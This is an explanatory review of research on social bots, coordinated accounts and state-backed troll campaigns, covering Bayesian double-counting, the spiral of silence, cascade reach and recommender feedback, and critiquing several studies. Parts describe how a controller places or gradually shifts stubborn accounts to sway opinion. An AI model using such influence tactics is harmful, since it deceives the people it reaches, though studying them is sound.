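Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal comparison would be a copy of the same network without bots, which nobody can create. They have to use their model to estimate that case, and their validation covers only the real network, where bots are present. No data can confirm that the average without bots would have been 0.58 in one discussion or 0.17 in another.

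Because of homophily, a model can also pass such a validation even if nobody influences anybody. If Trump's supporters and opponents mainly follow accounts that already agree with them, the average opinion of the accounts a user follows will predict that user's opinion. Deleting the bots will change the calculated averages, and the researcher will report an effect even though the bots changed no one's opinion.

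Even if the accounts do influence their followers, deleting them in the model differs from removing them from a platform. The model immediately passes the bots' influence to the remaining accounts that each person follows, then lets opinions settle again without regard to what people thought before. Real followers might read less, find similar accounts to follow, or keep the opinions they already had.

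The detector may also mislabel devoted human supporters as bots, since they too repost a lot without being reposted. The team tested it on six collections of hand-labelled accounts, which covered the debate but not Brexit or the Gilets Jaunes. If many of the 4,874 accounts labelled as bots among the Gilets Jaunes belonged to enthusiastic protesters, part of the estimated effect comes from deleting protesters.

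As in other models with stubborn agents, replacing the bots with equally stubborn people who post as often to the same followers would not change the result. To find out how the bots affected opinion, researchers have to compare real people whose exposure to bots differed for reasons unrelated to their prior beliefs.

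## Many accounts under one hidden controller

In a linear model of opinion, ten bots with small weights have the same effect as one source with a large weight. But for someone trying to work out whether a claim is true, ten people who reach the same conclusion independently are better evidence than one person with ten accounts, which are no better evidence than a single account.

### Counting one source ten times

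Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that the company building the tram line is about to go bankrupt. Ten accounts then post about whether it is, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A post warning of bankruptcy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely if the company is about to go bankrupt as if it is not. To update her belief, Ana converts 20% to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and multiplies the odds by each post's likelihood ratio.

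If all ten accounts report trouble and their owners judged independently, her odds become

0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4,

which is a probability of about 94%.

If one controller wrote all ten posts, only the first tells her anything. The other nine accounts would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1:

0.25 × 1.5 × 1⁹ = 0.375,

or about 27%. Even that is too high if the controller would have spread the story regardless of the facts. The first post then has a likelihood ratio of 1 as well, and Ana should stay at 20%.

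Ordinary users also repeat one another, but they can decide not to. Suppose Ben reads about the company in the newspaper and posts the story, and nine neighbours pass it on. If each neighbour passes on a true story 60% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ana's belief should rise to about 66%, well below 94% but far above 27%. A controlled account always passes the story on, whether or not it is true, so its repetition should not change her belief.

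A small suspicion should make a large difference to Ana. Ten independent accounts would all report trouble only 0.6% of the time even if the company were in trouble, whereas accounts with one controller always agree. Complete agreement is therefore itself a sign of a controller. If Ana had given just a 1% chance to the accounts sharing a controller who is right 60% of the time, the ten posts together would have a likelihood ratio of

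(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 2.9,

and her belief should rise only to 42%. But she would then be just as doubtful about ten honest neighbours who happened to agree. The calculation also requires her to see all ten accounts whatever they post. If her feed shows her only the posts that report trouble, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a controller.

### How much readers discount repetition

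Few people calculate like this, and most people probably give a repeated claim partial weight. Let *d* be the weight a reader gives each repetition, from 0 for no weight to 1 for the weight of an independent post. The ten posts then multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 1 + 9*d*.

| Weight given to each repetition (*d*) | Belief after ten posts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 48% |
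| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 94% |

Even a reader who ignores three quarters of each repetition ends up close to 50%.

Some experiments suggest that people discount agreement very little when it comes from a shared source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, compared a true consensus, based on several independent primary sources, with a false consensus, based on only one. In four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) tested 78 American adults on a realistic imitation of social media. Each judged 60 real-world claims after reading posts by people who disagreed, who agreed independently, or who agreed because they shared sources. Almost all participants moved towards the consensus.

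Equal confidence does not prove that people count every repetition in full, because participants may also have discounted the supposedly independent sources, suspecting that they relied on the same data. People do give more weight to independent sources when an experimenter makes the independence clear. A single value of *d* is therefore unlikely to hold for every reader and every claim.

These experiments also gave participants some way to notice that the posts had a common source, which readers of disguised accounts don't have. Even someone who would completely discount repeated posts they knew came from one source will count ten accounts as ten people if the controller gives each account a different name, photograph and wording. The experiments may therefore understate how much a well-hidden network can make people miscount.

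### When people who feel outnumbered stop speaking

A false consensus can affect what people say without changing what they believe. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how this can happen in her theory of the spiral of silence. In her theory, people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions others express and keep quiet if they think they are outnumbered. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which discourages more of its supporters from speaking. A minority's opinion may end up dominating public discussion because the minority was more confident or easier to hear.

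Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, used an agent-based simulation to see whether bots could start such a spiral. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, later reused its rules for human agents:

1. Each agent has a private opinion, for or against, which never changes. Chance assigns it, with equal probability for each side.
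2. Each agent has a fixed willingness to self-censor, between 0 and 1.
3. At every step, the agent looks at the neighbours who are speaking and calculates (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents). It adds the result to a running score, which cannot fall below 0.
4. A formula turns the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent speaks if its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

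Suppose Ana supports the tram line and has six neighbours who speak about it, three on each side. The balance is 0, so her score stays the same. If her score is 0.6, her confidence is about 0.29, which is above her willingness to self-censor of 0.2, so she speaks. Now two bots join her neighbours and post against the line. The balance becomes (3 − 5) / 8 = −0.25, her score falls to 0.35 and her confidence falls to about 0.17. She stops speaking after a single step, although she supports the line as much as before. Neighbours who support the line no longer count her as a supporter, so their confidence may fall next.

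The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a simulated network of 1,000 members. Without bots, each side won half the time. When as few as 20 to 40 members (2% to 4%) were bots, the side they supported won about two thirds of the time. That side still lost about a third of the contests, which readers can easily miss when headlines describe bots as "tipping" a debate.

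The bots' success depended on how many connections the network had, whether the bots were near its centre or its edge, and how convincingly they imitated people. Position also mattered for ordinary agents. In the model, the most central agent determined the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time, so one well-connected person could have about as much effect as dozens of bots.

The most important assumption is probably that opinion starts evenly split. When Cabrera and colleagues varied the settings of their version, which had no bots, the outcome was most sensitive to the initial division of opinion. Members of a smaller side found it much harder to keep speaking, and hardly any did so when their side's share was below about 30%. Twenty bots may be enough to break a tie, but that does not mean they could rescue a side with 30% support.

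An opinion may also be harder to silence in a real network than in the one Ross and colleagues simulated, because real networks contain communities whose members mostly talk to one another. Cabrera and colleagues found that dividing a network into more and smaller communities made it less likely that one opinion would fall silent everywhere, while more links between communities made it more likely. A minority could keep speaking in some communities after falling silent in others. Ana might stop posting in the town's main group but keep posting among her cycling friends.

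How well the model applies to real people also depends on how strongly they react to what they see online. Cabrera and colleagues cite evidence that online content affects people's estimates of public opinion only slightly. In the model, by contrast, the neighbours who speak determine every change in an agent's confidence.

A bot that always speaks differs from the people in the model, who all fall silent if most of the neighbours who speak oppose them for long enough. Real towns do have some residents who never keep quiet, but on an evenly divided issue they are unlikely to all be on the same side. A controller can put 20 bots on one side. Each bot differs little from an outspoken resident, and the advantage comes from one person choosing what all the bots say.

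### Passing as a member of the group

A controller gains more from extra accounts if readers think the accounts belong to people like themselves. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* (Freelon and Lokot, 2020) describes how Russian troll accounts used racial and political identities to infiltrate separate groups of genuine users on both the left and the right.

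In *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021) examined how people responded to such accounts. They collected replies, quote tweets and other tweets that mentioned IRA accounts between 8 October and 10 November 2016, around the American presidential election. After they removed tweets by the IRA's own accounts, about 210,000 remained, of which more than 130,000 mentioned a single account, @TEN_GOP.

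The team classified a random sample of 5,000 by hand. They could not interpret 511, often because the rest of the conversation had disappeared. Of the 4,489 they could interpret, 3,459 (77%) supported the ideas or worldview the account professed and 614 (14%) attacked them. The rest were unrelated comments or lists of account names meant to draw other users' attention.

Linvill and colleagues then trained a program on the hand-classified tweets and used it to estimate the probability that each remaining tweet was supportive. The average was 0.70 for accounts posing as right-wing Americans and 0.67 for those posing as left-wing ones. It was lower for accounts that played hashtag word games and did not claim to belong to a political group. Accounts posing as local news services received about as much support as the political ones until the week before the election, when their share of supportive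 tweets dipped.

Ordinary users received about as much support as the IRA accounts by the same measure. Linvill and colleagues took 100,000 tweets from the same period that contained "Trump" or "Clinton" and applied their program to those that mentioned another account. The average was 0.68. The program had learned from replies to IRA accounts, so it may be less accurate for other conversations, but the similar averages suggest that people treated the disguised accounts much as they treated anyone else they talked politics with.

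So the disguise seems to have worked, but the replies do not show that @TEN_GOP changed anyone's opinion, since its followers probably agreed with it already. People who disagreed may never have seen it or may not have bothered to answer. A supportive reply could also have been about the topic rather than the account. For example, one reply that the team counted as supportive complained about illegal workers on New York building sites.

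On days when at least 40% of the tweets mentioning one of the right-wing accounts were supportive, that account's follower growth rate was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher than on its less supportive days. On its most supportive days, it also received about 40% more reposts. The left-wing accounts showed no such clear pattern. Linvill and colleagues stress that the relationship is not causal. A popular topic could bring an account both friendly replies and new followers on the same day.

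### When the coordinated accounts may be genuine

Cinelli and colleagues examined how tweets about the 2019 British general election spread, to compare coordinated accounts with others. They identified the coordinated accounts by their similar reposts and did not establish that any of them were fake.

The team studied 49,331 tweets and the cascade, or tree of reposts, that grew from each one. An account outside the coordinated group wrote each tweet, and at least one coordinated account reposted it. Of the 205,277 users who reposted the tweets, 1,192 were coordinated. Twitter did not record where a user had seen a tweet, so the team assumed that the user saw it from the followed account that had posted or reposted it most recently.

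| Average | Coordinated | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes before reposting | 259 | 354 |
| Reposts directly from the account's repost | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts reposted about an hour and a half sooner, but each drew in only slightly more users. Devoted supporters who check Twitter all day would also repost early, so early reposting does not show that accounts share a hidden controller.

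Cinelli and colleagues also counted the links between coordinated and non-coordinated accounts in each cascade. The share of these links rose with the share of coordinated accounts and levelled off at around 50%. They concluded that once coordinated accounts make up about half of a cascade, adding more does not further help reach other users, and that using a limited number is a particularly effective tactic.

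The ceiling does not support such a strong conclusion. Mixed links run in both directions, so the count also includes coordinated accounts reposting ordinary users. Suppose ten coordinated accounts directly repost Ben, an ordinary user, and nobody else does. All ten links are mixed, even though the coordinated accounts have not reached any ordinary users.

A figure near 50% can also arise by chance. If a share *x* of accounts is coordinated and links join accounts at random, the expected share of mixed links is 2x(1 − x), which is at most 50%. The team's fitted curve, 0.578 × (1 − e⁻³·¹ˣ), stays fairly close to this until half the accounts are coordinated:

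| Coordinated share of accounts | Mixed links on the fitted curve | Mixed links if pairing is random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 75% | 52% | 38% |

Every original author was outside the coordinated group, so each coordinated account that reposted an author directly added a mixed link. This may explain the gap in the last row. The curve also compares different cascades. To learn whether more coordinated accounts would have brought in more people, a researcher would have to vary the number of those accounts for the same tweet.

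Genuine activists and controlled accounts can look alike in such cascades, since both can repost early, raise the totals that other users see and make opponents feel outnumbered. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that a large cascade with few coordinated accounts could come from either successful manipulation or a real grassroots initiative.

The two still give Ana different evidence. If a residents' association asks its members to post the same message about the tram line and ten of them do, she is right to think that ten people support it. Her only mistake would be to treat the ten as a random sample of the town, or to believe that each had studied the question independently. If one member writes all ten posts from invented accounts, she is also wrong about the number of supporters.

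Real activists can also encourage this mistake. An organiser may ask members to reword the message and not mention the association, so that their posts look spontaneous. Ana then counts the right number of people but gives too much weight to their agreement. Hidden coordination among real people can therefore lead her to double count arguments, as a network of fake accounts does, but it involves no invented supporters.

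## Where controlled accounts sit in a network and how far their messages spread

Ana's place in her town's online discussion comes from her everyday social life. She follows old school friends and people she cycles with, and they follow her back. Someone who sets up an account to influence the town starts without these connections, but can choose whom the account addresses, which groups it joins and what it pretends to be. Theorists have calculated how much influence a well-chosen position could give an account, and other researchers have measured how far the messages of actual campaigns spread.

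### The value of a chosen position

*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* works out which followers would make the most difference if a controller could get only a few people to follow a stubborn agent. The answer depends on the controller's goal. The controller may want to raise the average opinion, or to get as many people as possible above some threshold, such as the level of support at which they would vote for something. It may also want to change the variance, or spread, of opinions, increasing it to divide people or reducing it to reconcile them.

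One of the paper's examples is a line of 50 persuadable people with a stubborn person at each end. This is like a street where everyone listens only to their next-door neighbours, with Eva, who will always oppose the tram line, at one end and someone who will always support it at the other. In the long run, opinions rise evenly along the street, from 0.02 next door to Eva to 0.98 next door to the supporter. The average is 0.50, and 25 of the 50 people are above 0.5.

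An account fixed at 1 now joins the network, with one follower who gives it as much weight as each neighbour. If the follower lives next door to Eva, the follower's opinion settles at 0.505. Everyone further along the street settles higher, so all 50 opinions end up above 0.5, and the average rises to 0.75. If the follower lives next door to the supporter instead, the average rises only to 0.505, and the number of people above 0.5 stays at 25.

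The followers an account needs depend on its goal. The paper's account needed nine followers to bring the average opinion close to 1. Two accounts with opposite opinions and seven followers between them divided the street, raising the variance of opinions from 0.082 to 0.232, where the maximum is 0.25.

The paper then applied the same calculation to Twitter discussions of Brexit and the Gilets Jaunes. An account with 100 well-chosen followers, posting no more often than the average user, would bring 1,197 people (1.5% of persuadable users) above 0.5 in the Brexit discussion and 403 (1.0%) in the Gilets Jaunes discussion. These figures assume that all 100 people the controller chooses will follow the account, which the controller can't ensure, and that they will treat it like any other account that posts as often.

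People in this model also become harder to move as they see more posts. The paper proves that their expected opinions still end up where DeGroot averaging would take them, provided they don't harden too fast, meaning that the weights they give to successive posts must add up to infinity. Someone whose opinion is the plain average of every post they have seen meets this condition, because the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. Weights that halve every round, as when people quickly get used to a bot's posts, do not meet it.

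The theorem describes where opinions end up, but not how long they take to get there. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and one post in 20 comes from a bot fixed at 1. People whose opinions never harden pass 0.5 after 14 rounds, as before. If people instead average all the posts they have ever seen, their expected opinion is 0.15 after 14 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000. Reaching 0.5 takes more than half a million rounds, which is longer than any campaign lasts.

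### Accounts that change their position on purpose

A controller can also plan what an account will say over time. Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, simulated this in artificial networks of 1,000 or 2,000 members, divided into communities. They assumed bounded confidence, which means that people ignore opinions too far from their own. Opinions started between 0 and 1, and each member listened only to connections whose opinions differed from their own by no more than a personal limit, which was between 0.05 and 0.25.

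Some of the stubborn agents held an opinion of 1 throughout. They quickly attracted about 30% of the population, mostly people who already leaned that way, and lost contact with the rest. Without stubborn agents, the average opinion was about 0.50. A few stubborn agents raised it to between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on their position in the network, and larger numbers raised it to at most about 0.70.

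Other stubborn agents started at 0.5 and moved up by 0.1 at regular intervals until they reached 1. One such agent among 1,000 members brought at least 85% of them to within 0.05 of 1.

Ana, for example, has an opinion of 0.4 and a limit of 0.2, so she ignores an account at 1. But she listens to an account at 0.5 and moves towards it. When that account goes to 0.6, it is still within her limit, so it can lead her upwards step by step. Friends who would have ignored the account listen to her, and some of them follow.

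Careful placement mattered much less for these shifting agents, and sometimes backfired. When several of them held the most influential positions, a large group gathered around 0.5 so quickly that it lost contact with people nearer 0. Randomly placed agents pulled people in more slowly and left fewer of them behind.

The shifting agent changes its opinion in pursuit of a fixed aim, so the long-run formula for stubborn agents does not apply to it until its opinion stops changing. Ordinary people's views also drift, but seldom on a schedule that someone set in advance.

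The 85% figure depends on some generous assumptions. Tarantino and colleagues turned existing members of the network into stubborn agents instead of adding new accounts. The average member had 20 connections, and the converted members kept all of theirs. This is more like hijacking an existing user's account than opening a fake one, which helps explain why even random placement worked well. The simulation also doesn't include any memory of an account's earlier, moderate views. Tarantino and colleagues add that shifting agents take longer to work and would cost more to run, and that they tested only one type of network and one rule for changing opinions.

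### Measuring real accounts against the best position

In *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024) used an influence count to find out how well actual coordinated accounts were placed. They counted the ordinary users who reposted directly from each coordinated account in a cascade, then added up these numbers. The count excludes other coordinated accounts and people further down the chain.

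Suppose Cleo writes a post about the tram line and Ana, Ben and Dev repost it from her. Five people then repost it from Ben, two from Dev and nobody from Ana. If Dev's is the only coordinated account, the influence count is 2. The best place for a single coordinated account would have been Ben's, with a count of 5. Dividing the observed count by the best possible one gives

2 / 5 = 0.4,

so the account achieved 40% of what one account could have achieved in that cascade.

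The 2024 study analyzed 4,119 of the cascades that Cinelli and colleagues had reconstructed from the 2019 British general election, each with at least 15 users and one coordinated account. In the largest cascades, about 10% of users had reposted directly from a coordinated account. In randomly generated cascades, that share reached about 60% when coordinated accounts were placed in the best possible positions and made up some 30% of all accounts. In the largest real cascades they made up only about 1%, which explains much of the gap.

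The coordinated accounts were also poorly placed. Di Marco and colleagues moved the "coordinated" labels to random accounts in each cascade and recalculated the counts. The new counts were very similar to the real ones, and very different from those of a placement strategy that used the same number of accounts.

In their 2026 paper, Di Marco and colleagues found a way to calculate the best possible placement exactly for any given number of accounts. In small cascades the coordinated accounts sometimes came close to it. In larger ones they typically achieved about 10% of the best possible count. (The earlier 10% was a share of the users in the cascade, so the two figures measure different things.)

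Part of this shortfall probably comes from how the data were collected. Every cascade began with a tweet by an account outside the coordinated group, and most people reposted directly from the author. The calculation of the best placement can put a coordinated account in the author's place, which none of the real ones could occupy. If 90 of 100 users repost from the author, a coordinated author scores 90 and a coordinated account anywhere else scores at most 10. The two rough figures fit this explanation, because if reaching 10% of users was 10% of the best possible result, the best placement must have reached nearly everyone.

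The comparison with random placement is more reliable, because a randomly chosen account is rarely the author. It suggests that nobody had placed these accounts with much care, which would not be surprising if they belonged to enthusiastic party supporters.

### State-backed campaigns in simulated cascades

The results were quite different for accounts that a platform had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. Di Marco and colleagues did not have the individual cascades for these accounts, so they built networks of who had reposted whom and simulated how a message might spread.

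1. All the campaign accounts in a network start with the message.
2. Each user who receives it gets one chance to pass it on to each person who had reposted them in the real data.
3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3. Someone who has reposted three users with the message therefore gets it with a probability of 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.
4. When no one is left to pass it on, the researchers count everyone who has it.

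They repeated the simulation with the same number of accounts chosen at random, then with the same number from the network's core, where well-connected users are linked to one another. Random accounts usually did worst. The campaign accounts often did about as well as the core accounts, and in most of the Iranian campaigns and the one from Ecuador they did better. Those in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally compared less favorably. The number of campaign accounts explained little of the difference (r = 0.14, p = 0.61).

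The 0.3 rate is an assumption, applied equally to every pair of users and every message. The ranking of the three groups hardly changed when the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. But the simulation leaves out what the messages said, when people saw them and how the platform ranked them. Di Marco and colleagues therefore describe their results as estimates of "structural diffusion potential", meaning how far a message could spread from those positions if users passed it on at the assumed rate.

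The researchers' counting method also makes it hard for a campaign to score low, because the total includes the accounts that had the message at the start. In the network for a campaign from the United Arab Emirates, 2,148 of 5,875 accounts belonged to the campaign, so 37% of the network counted as reached before the message spread. The total for the core accounts includes the same head start, which pushes the ratio between the two totals towards 1. This matters much less in one of the Russian networks, where only seven of 10,141 accounts belonged to the campaign.

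The British and state-backed results came from different methods, so Di Marco and colleagues checked whether that explained the difference between them. In each state-backed network, they started from the account whose messages could reach the most users and traced a tree of reposts outward. They compared the campaign accounts' influence count in that tree with the highest possible count. Most counts came close, which suggests that the difference lies in the data. The researchers say that the British campaign may not have been very effective, or that the search for similar behaviour may have picked out the wrong accounts.

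There are other possible reasons. Each tree combines reposts of many different messages, so a campaign account could sit at the top of one even if no single message travelled along it. The state-backed data also cover only the campaigns and people discussing the same topics, which may make campaign accounts look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole.

### Small in total, large per account

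How much a campaign spreads in total can be very different from how much each of its accounts spreads. Salamanos and Iordanou (2020), in *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, examined 152.5 million tweets that 9.9 million users posted in the seven weeks before the election. These users included 822 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, more than half of them Iranian and most of the others Russian. The study calls them trolls, although some may have been automated.

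The researchers reconstructed about 46,000 cascades, each with a link or picture that at least 100 people reposted. They credited every repost to the account the person had most likely got the tweet from. Multiplying their averages by the number of accounts gives the totals in this table.

| | State-backed accounts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the cascades | 233 | 3,633,457 |
| Average number of users directly influenced | 383 | 5.35 |
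| Total | About 89,000 | About 19.4 million |
| Share of the total | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Accounts with any direct influence | 21 | 118,960 |

The average state-backed account had about 70 times as much influence as the average ordinary user. As a group, however, state-backed accounts had only about half a percent of the total influence, because ordinary users outnumbered them by more than 15,000 to one.

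Ordinary users also started the biggest cascades, including all 101 in which more than 10,000 people reposted. The largest cascade started by a state-backed account had about 7,500 reposters. State-backed accounts started 423 cascades, and 4% of these passed 1,000 reposters, compared with 6% of cascades started by other accounts.

Of the 233 accounts, 212 had no direct influence, so the average of 383 is typical of hardly any of them. The other 21 influenced an average of more than 4,000 users each. The most influential, @TEN_GOP, ranked 34th among all the accounts in the cascades. Only three others were in the top 1,000, and all four had American political personas.

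The average ordinary user is also easy to outperform. Most of the 3.6 million only reposted something, while the people behind the state-backed accounts were working to attract attention. Hillary Clinton's account ranked first. Comparing the state-backed accounts with those of activists, commentators and party staff would better show whether they had an unusual advantage.

Salamanos and Iordanou did not know who followed whom, so they inferred it from replies, mentions and reposts. To check whether their result depended on how they assigned credit, they also tried dividing it among accounts. If three accounts put a tweet in front of Ana and she reposts it, each gets 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 of a point. On this measure, the average state-backed account still scored 83 times as high as the average ordinary one.

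The 0.5% figure depends on who counts as ordinary. Twitter later suspended 220 of the top 1,000 accounts that were not on its list of state-backed ones. Some of these may have belonged to unidentified campaigns, which would make 0.5% too low, but others may have been real people who broke the rules.

*On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, suggests that a few accounts may have done so well by joining existing communities and seeking out their opinion leaders, rather than by introducing new material. The later version's figures are consistent with this, since accounts among the 1,000 most influential made about 1,100 of the reposts in @TEN_GOP's cascades. But these were only about 1% of that account's reposts, so most of its reach did not come directly from the most influential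 users.

### Following links from one platform to another

Tracing reposts works only within a single platform. If someone sees a link on Twitter and posts it on Reddit, there is no record of the connection. *Disinformation Warfare* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) estimated such connections from timing, using a Hawkes process, a kind of statistical model also used to study earthquakes and their aftershocks.

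In a Hawkes process, each community posts a given link at some background rate, unprompted by the other communities in the model. Each posting makes further postings more likely for a while, in the same community and in others. If postings on Reddit regularly bunch up soon after postings by trolls, the model attributes some of them to the trolls. It estimates a weight for each pair of communities. A weight of 0.1 from trolls to Reddit would mean that 1,000 postings by trolls lead to about 100 extra ones on Reddit. If Reddit had 10,000 postings in total, the trolls would have caused 1% of them.

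Zannettou and colleagues took the links tweeted by about 1,000 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency and looked for them on the rest of Twitter, on Reddit and on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The last column below is their estimated shares multiplied by the number of postings.

| | Postings of these links | Share caused by the trolls | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
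| Rest of Twitter | 1,537,612 | 0.01% | 150 |
| Reddit | 9,531 | 0.62% | 60 |
| /pol/ | 1,685 | 0.93% | 16 |

The trolls had the smallest share on Twitter but probably caused the most postings there, because Twitter had so many more postings in total. All three numbers are much smaller than the 1,461 times the trolls themselves posted the links.

The trolls' estimated influence on Twitter was about four times as high for links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, as for other news (about 2.4% compared with 0.61%). But the estimate for RT rests on 19 links, which other Twitter users posted 118 times, so 2.4% is about three postings.

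The data came from a 1% sample of Twitter. When the sample misses a troll's tweet, the model attributes its effects to other accounts or to the background rate, so the estimates may be too low. They may also be too high, because trolls and ordinary users can react to the same news story within minutes of each other without seeing each other's posts, and the model may count that as influence.

Some months later the same group obtained far better data. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) used about ten million posts by Russian and Iranian state-backed accounts, this time from lists that Twitter and Reddit had published. It described the Russian accounts as extremely influential in spreading links on Twitter, whereas the first study had called the trolls' effect minor. They were also more influential than the Iranian accounts on Twitter, Reddit and the lightly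 moderated network Gab, but not on /pol/.

The second study has better coverage, with about nine million tweets from Russian accounts instead of 27,000. The accounts did not necessarily have that much influence on Americans, because more than half of the tweets were in Russian and much of the early activity concerned the conflict in Ukraine.

The ranking of Russia and Iran can be reconciled with the simulations by Di Marco and colleagues, in which most Iranian campaigns did better than the Russian ones. The simulations compare each campaign with the best-connected accounts in its own network, and a campaign with an excellent position in a small conversation can still spread fewer links than one with a mediocre position in a large conversation.

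### Why reach is not persuasion

Reposts and links show that a message travelled, but none of these studies recorded what people thought before and after they received it. Salamanos and Iordanou assume that people who repost a tweet usually agree with it. If 383 people repost @TEN_GOP because they already share the view it expresses, the influence count is 383, even though there may have been no change in opinion. The count also misses an undecided reader who changes her mind after seeing the same tweet but tells nobody. Only a survey that asked her opinion before and after could detect that change.

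Reach and persuasion may even conflict. On Eva's street, the new account gained far more from a follower next door to her than from one next door to the supporter. But a real account would find the supporter's neighbour much easier to win, because that person already agrees with it. A campaign that collects followers and reposts wherever they are easiest to get will therefore tend to attract people whose opinions can't shift much further. These people can still help the campaign if they pass its messages on to friends who disagree.

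## Influence that arrives through feeds and through other users

An inauthentic account may change Ana's opinion even if she never reads anything it posts. Ben may read its posts and repeat their message to her, as ordinary users did when they reposted @TEN_GOP in 2016. The account's likes and clicks may also affect the platform's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in her feed.

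Models with stubborn agents already allow for people like Ben. In the example with Eva, the bot brought Ana to 0.77 and Ben, who never read it, to 0.62, though both would otherwise have ended at 0. A researcher who uses Ben as the comparison for Ana will find a difference of only 0.15, because the bot changed Ben's opinion too.

### A recommender that learns from a bot

Suppose Ana's opinion is at 0.4 and the platform has room for one more post in her feed, either Ben's (0.3) or Dev's (0.9). In its records, people engaged with 45 of 100 posts close to their own views and 40 of 100 distant ones, so it picks Ben's. A bot then engages with 20 out of 20 distant posts. This raises the rate for distant posts to 60 out of 120, or 50%, so the platform shows Ana Dev's post instead. If she gives the post she sees half the weight, she moves to 0.65 instead of 0.35, even though she has read only what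 a real person wrote.

Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, simulated a recommender of this kind. They ran a population of 100 people twice with the same random seed, once with a bot and once without. The people's opinions started around 0.4, and the bot stayed at 0.8. The people all had links to one another, but none had a link to the bot. In each round:

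1. The recommender gives each person a feed of opinions that others have expressed, which are noisy versions of what they privately think.
2. The person engages with an opinion with a probability equal to its distance from their own. Someone at 0.4 engages with an opinion of 0.8 40% of the time, and with one of 0.5 only 10% of the time.
3. Anyone who engages updates their own opinion by a Bayesian rule, which treats the other opinion as evidence.

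The recommender uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate from past rounds how distance affects engagement. It then shows people what it predicts they will engage with. It fills the feeds at random for the first ten of the 100 rounds to collect data for these estimates.

The bot shifted the average opinion by 5%. It had no followers, but the recommender could still show people its posts, and an average of 2.5 people engaged with it in each round, or about 225 engagements over the last 90 rounds in a population of 100. So people still had contact with the bot without following it. The phrase "limited direct interactions" in the abstract of the journal version, *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (2022), is more accurate than the title.

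The 5% therefore combines three effects: the bot influenced people who saw its posts, those people influenced others, and the bot changed what the recommender learned. To isolate the last effect, a modeller would have to let the recommender learn from the bot without showing anyone the bot's posts.

Pescetelli and colleagues also compared each person's opinion in the two runs and found that nearly everyone's differed, by 33 to 48 percentage points. Such large individual shifts can produce a small average shift only if most of them cancel out. For example, if everyone moved by 40 points and the average rose by 5, about 56% of people would have moved up and 44% down.

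The Bayesian rule makes this kind of divergence likely. In a common version, people multiply their odds by the odds of the opinion they see. Someone at 0.4 who engages with an opinion of 0.8 moves to 0.73, while averaging would take them to 0.60. Two people at 0.3 who engage with each other both drop to 0.16. An early chance encounter can therefore send someone towards either extreme. Adding any new participant might change who meets whom, so the large individual differences do not show that the bot drew people to its side. A third run, with an extra ordinary person in place of the bot, would help show how much of the change came from the bot's fixed opinion.

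The main simulation also assumes that people prefer to engage with views unlike their own, which favours an account with unusual views. A sensitivity test in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* found that the bot had more effect when its opinion was further from the average. Real people may react differently. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, laboratory experiments typically find that people move towards one another's opinions, while observational studies of online networks suggest that they ignore distant opinions or move away from them. If the observational studies are right, a bot with an opinion of 0.8 might have no effect on someone at 0.4, or might lower that person's opinion further.

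The idea that recommenders learn about politics from users' behaviour has better support. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* reproduced this process for ordinary users. When the experimenters weakened the political information in a trained recommender, its accuracy hardly changed, but the political leaning and diversity of its recommendations changed drastically. What a recommender has learned about politics can therefore greatly affect what people see. The experiment did not test whether a few bots could change what a recommender learns.

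### Why a weaker bot can spread its views further

Earlier field research had found that bots have few human contacts but that their content still spreads quickly. To explain this, Keijzer and Mäs argued that bots may succeed because they have little influence on the people they reach.

In their simulations, people form a ring, each linked to their nearest neighbours. Each person holds several beliefs, for example about where the coronavirus came from. At each step, someone tells a neighbour one belief on which they disagree, and the neighbour adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two have in common. The belief is passed on unchanged, as in a repost, whereas in averaging models Ben can pass on only his own opinion after the bot has shifted it.

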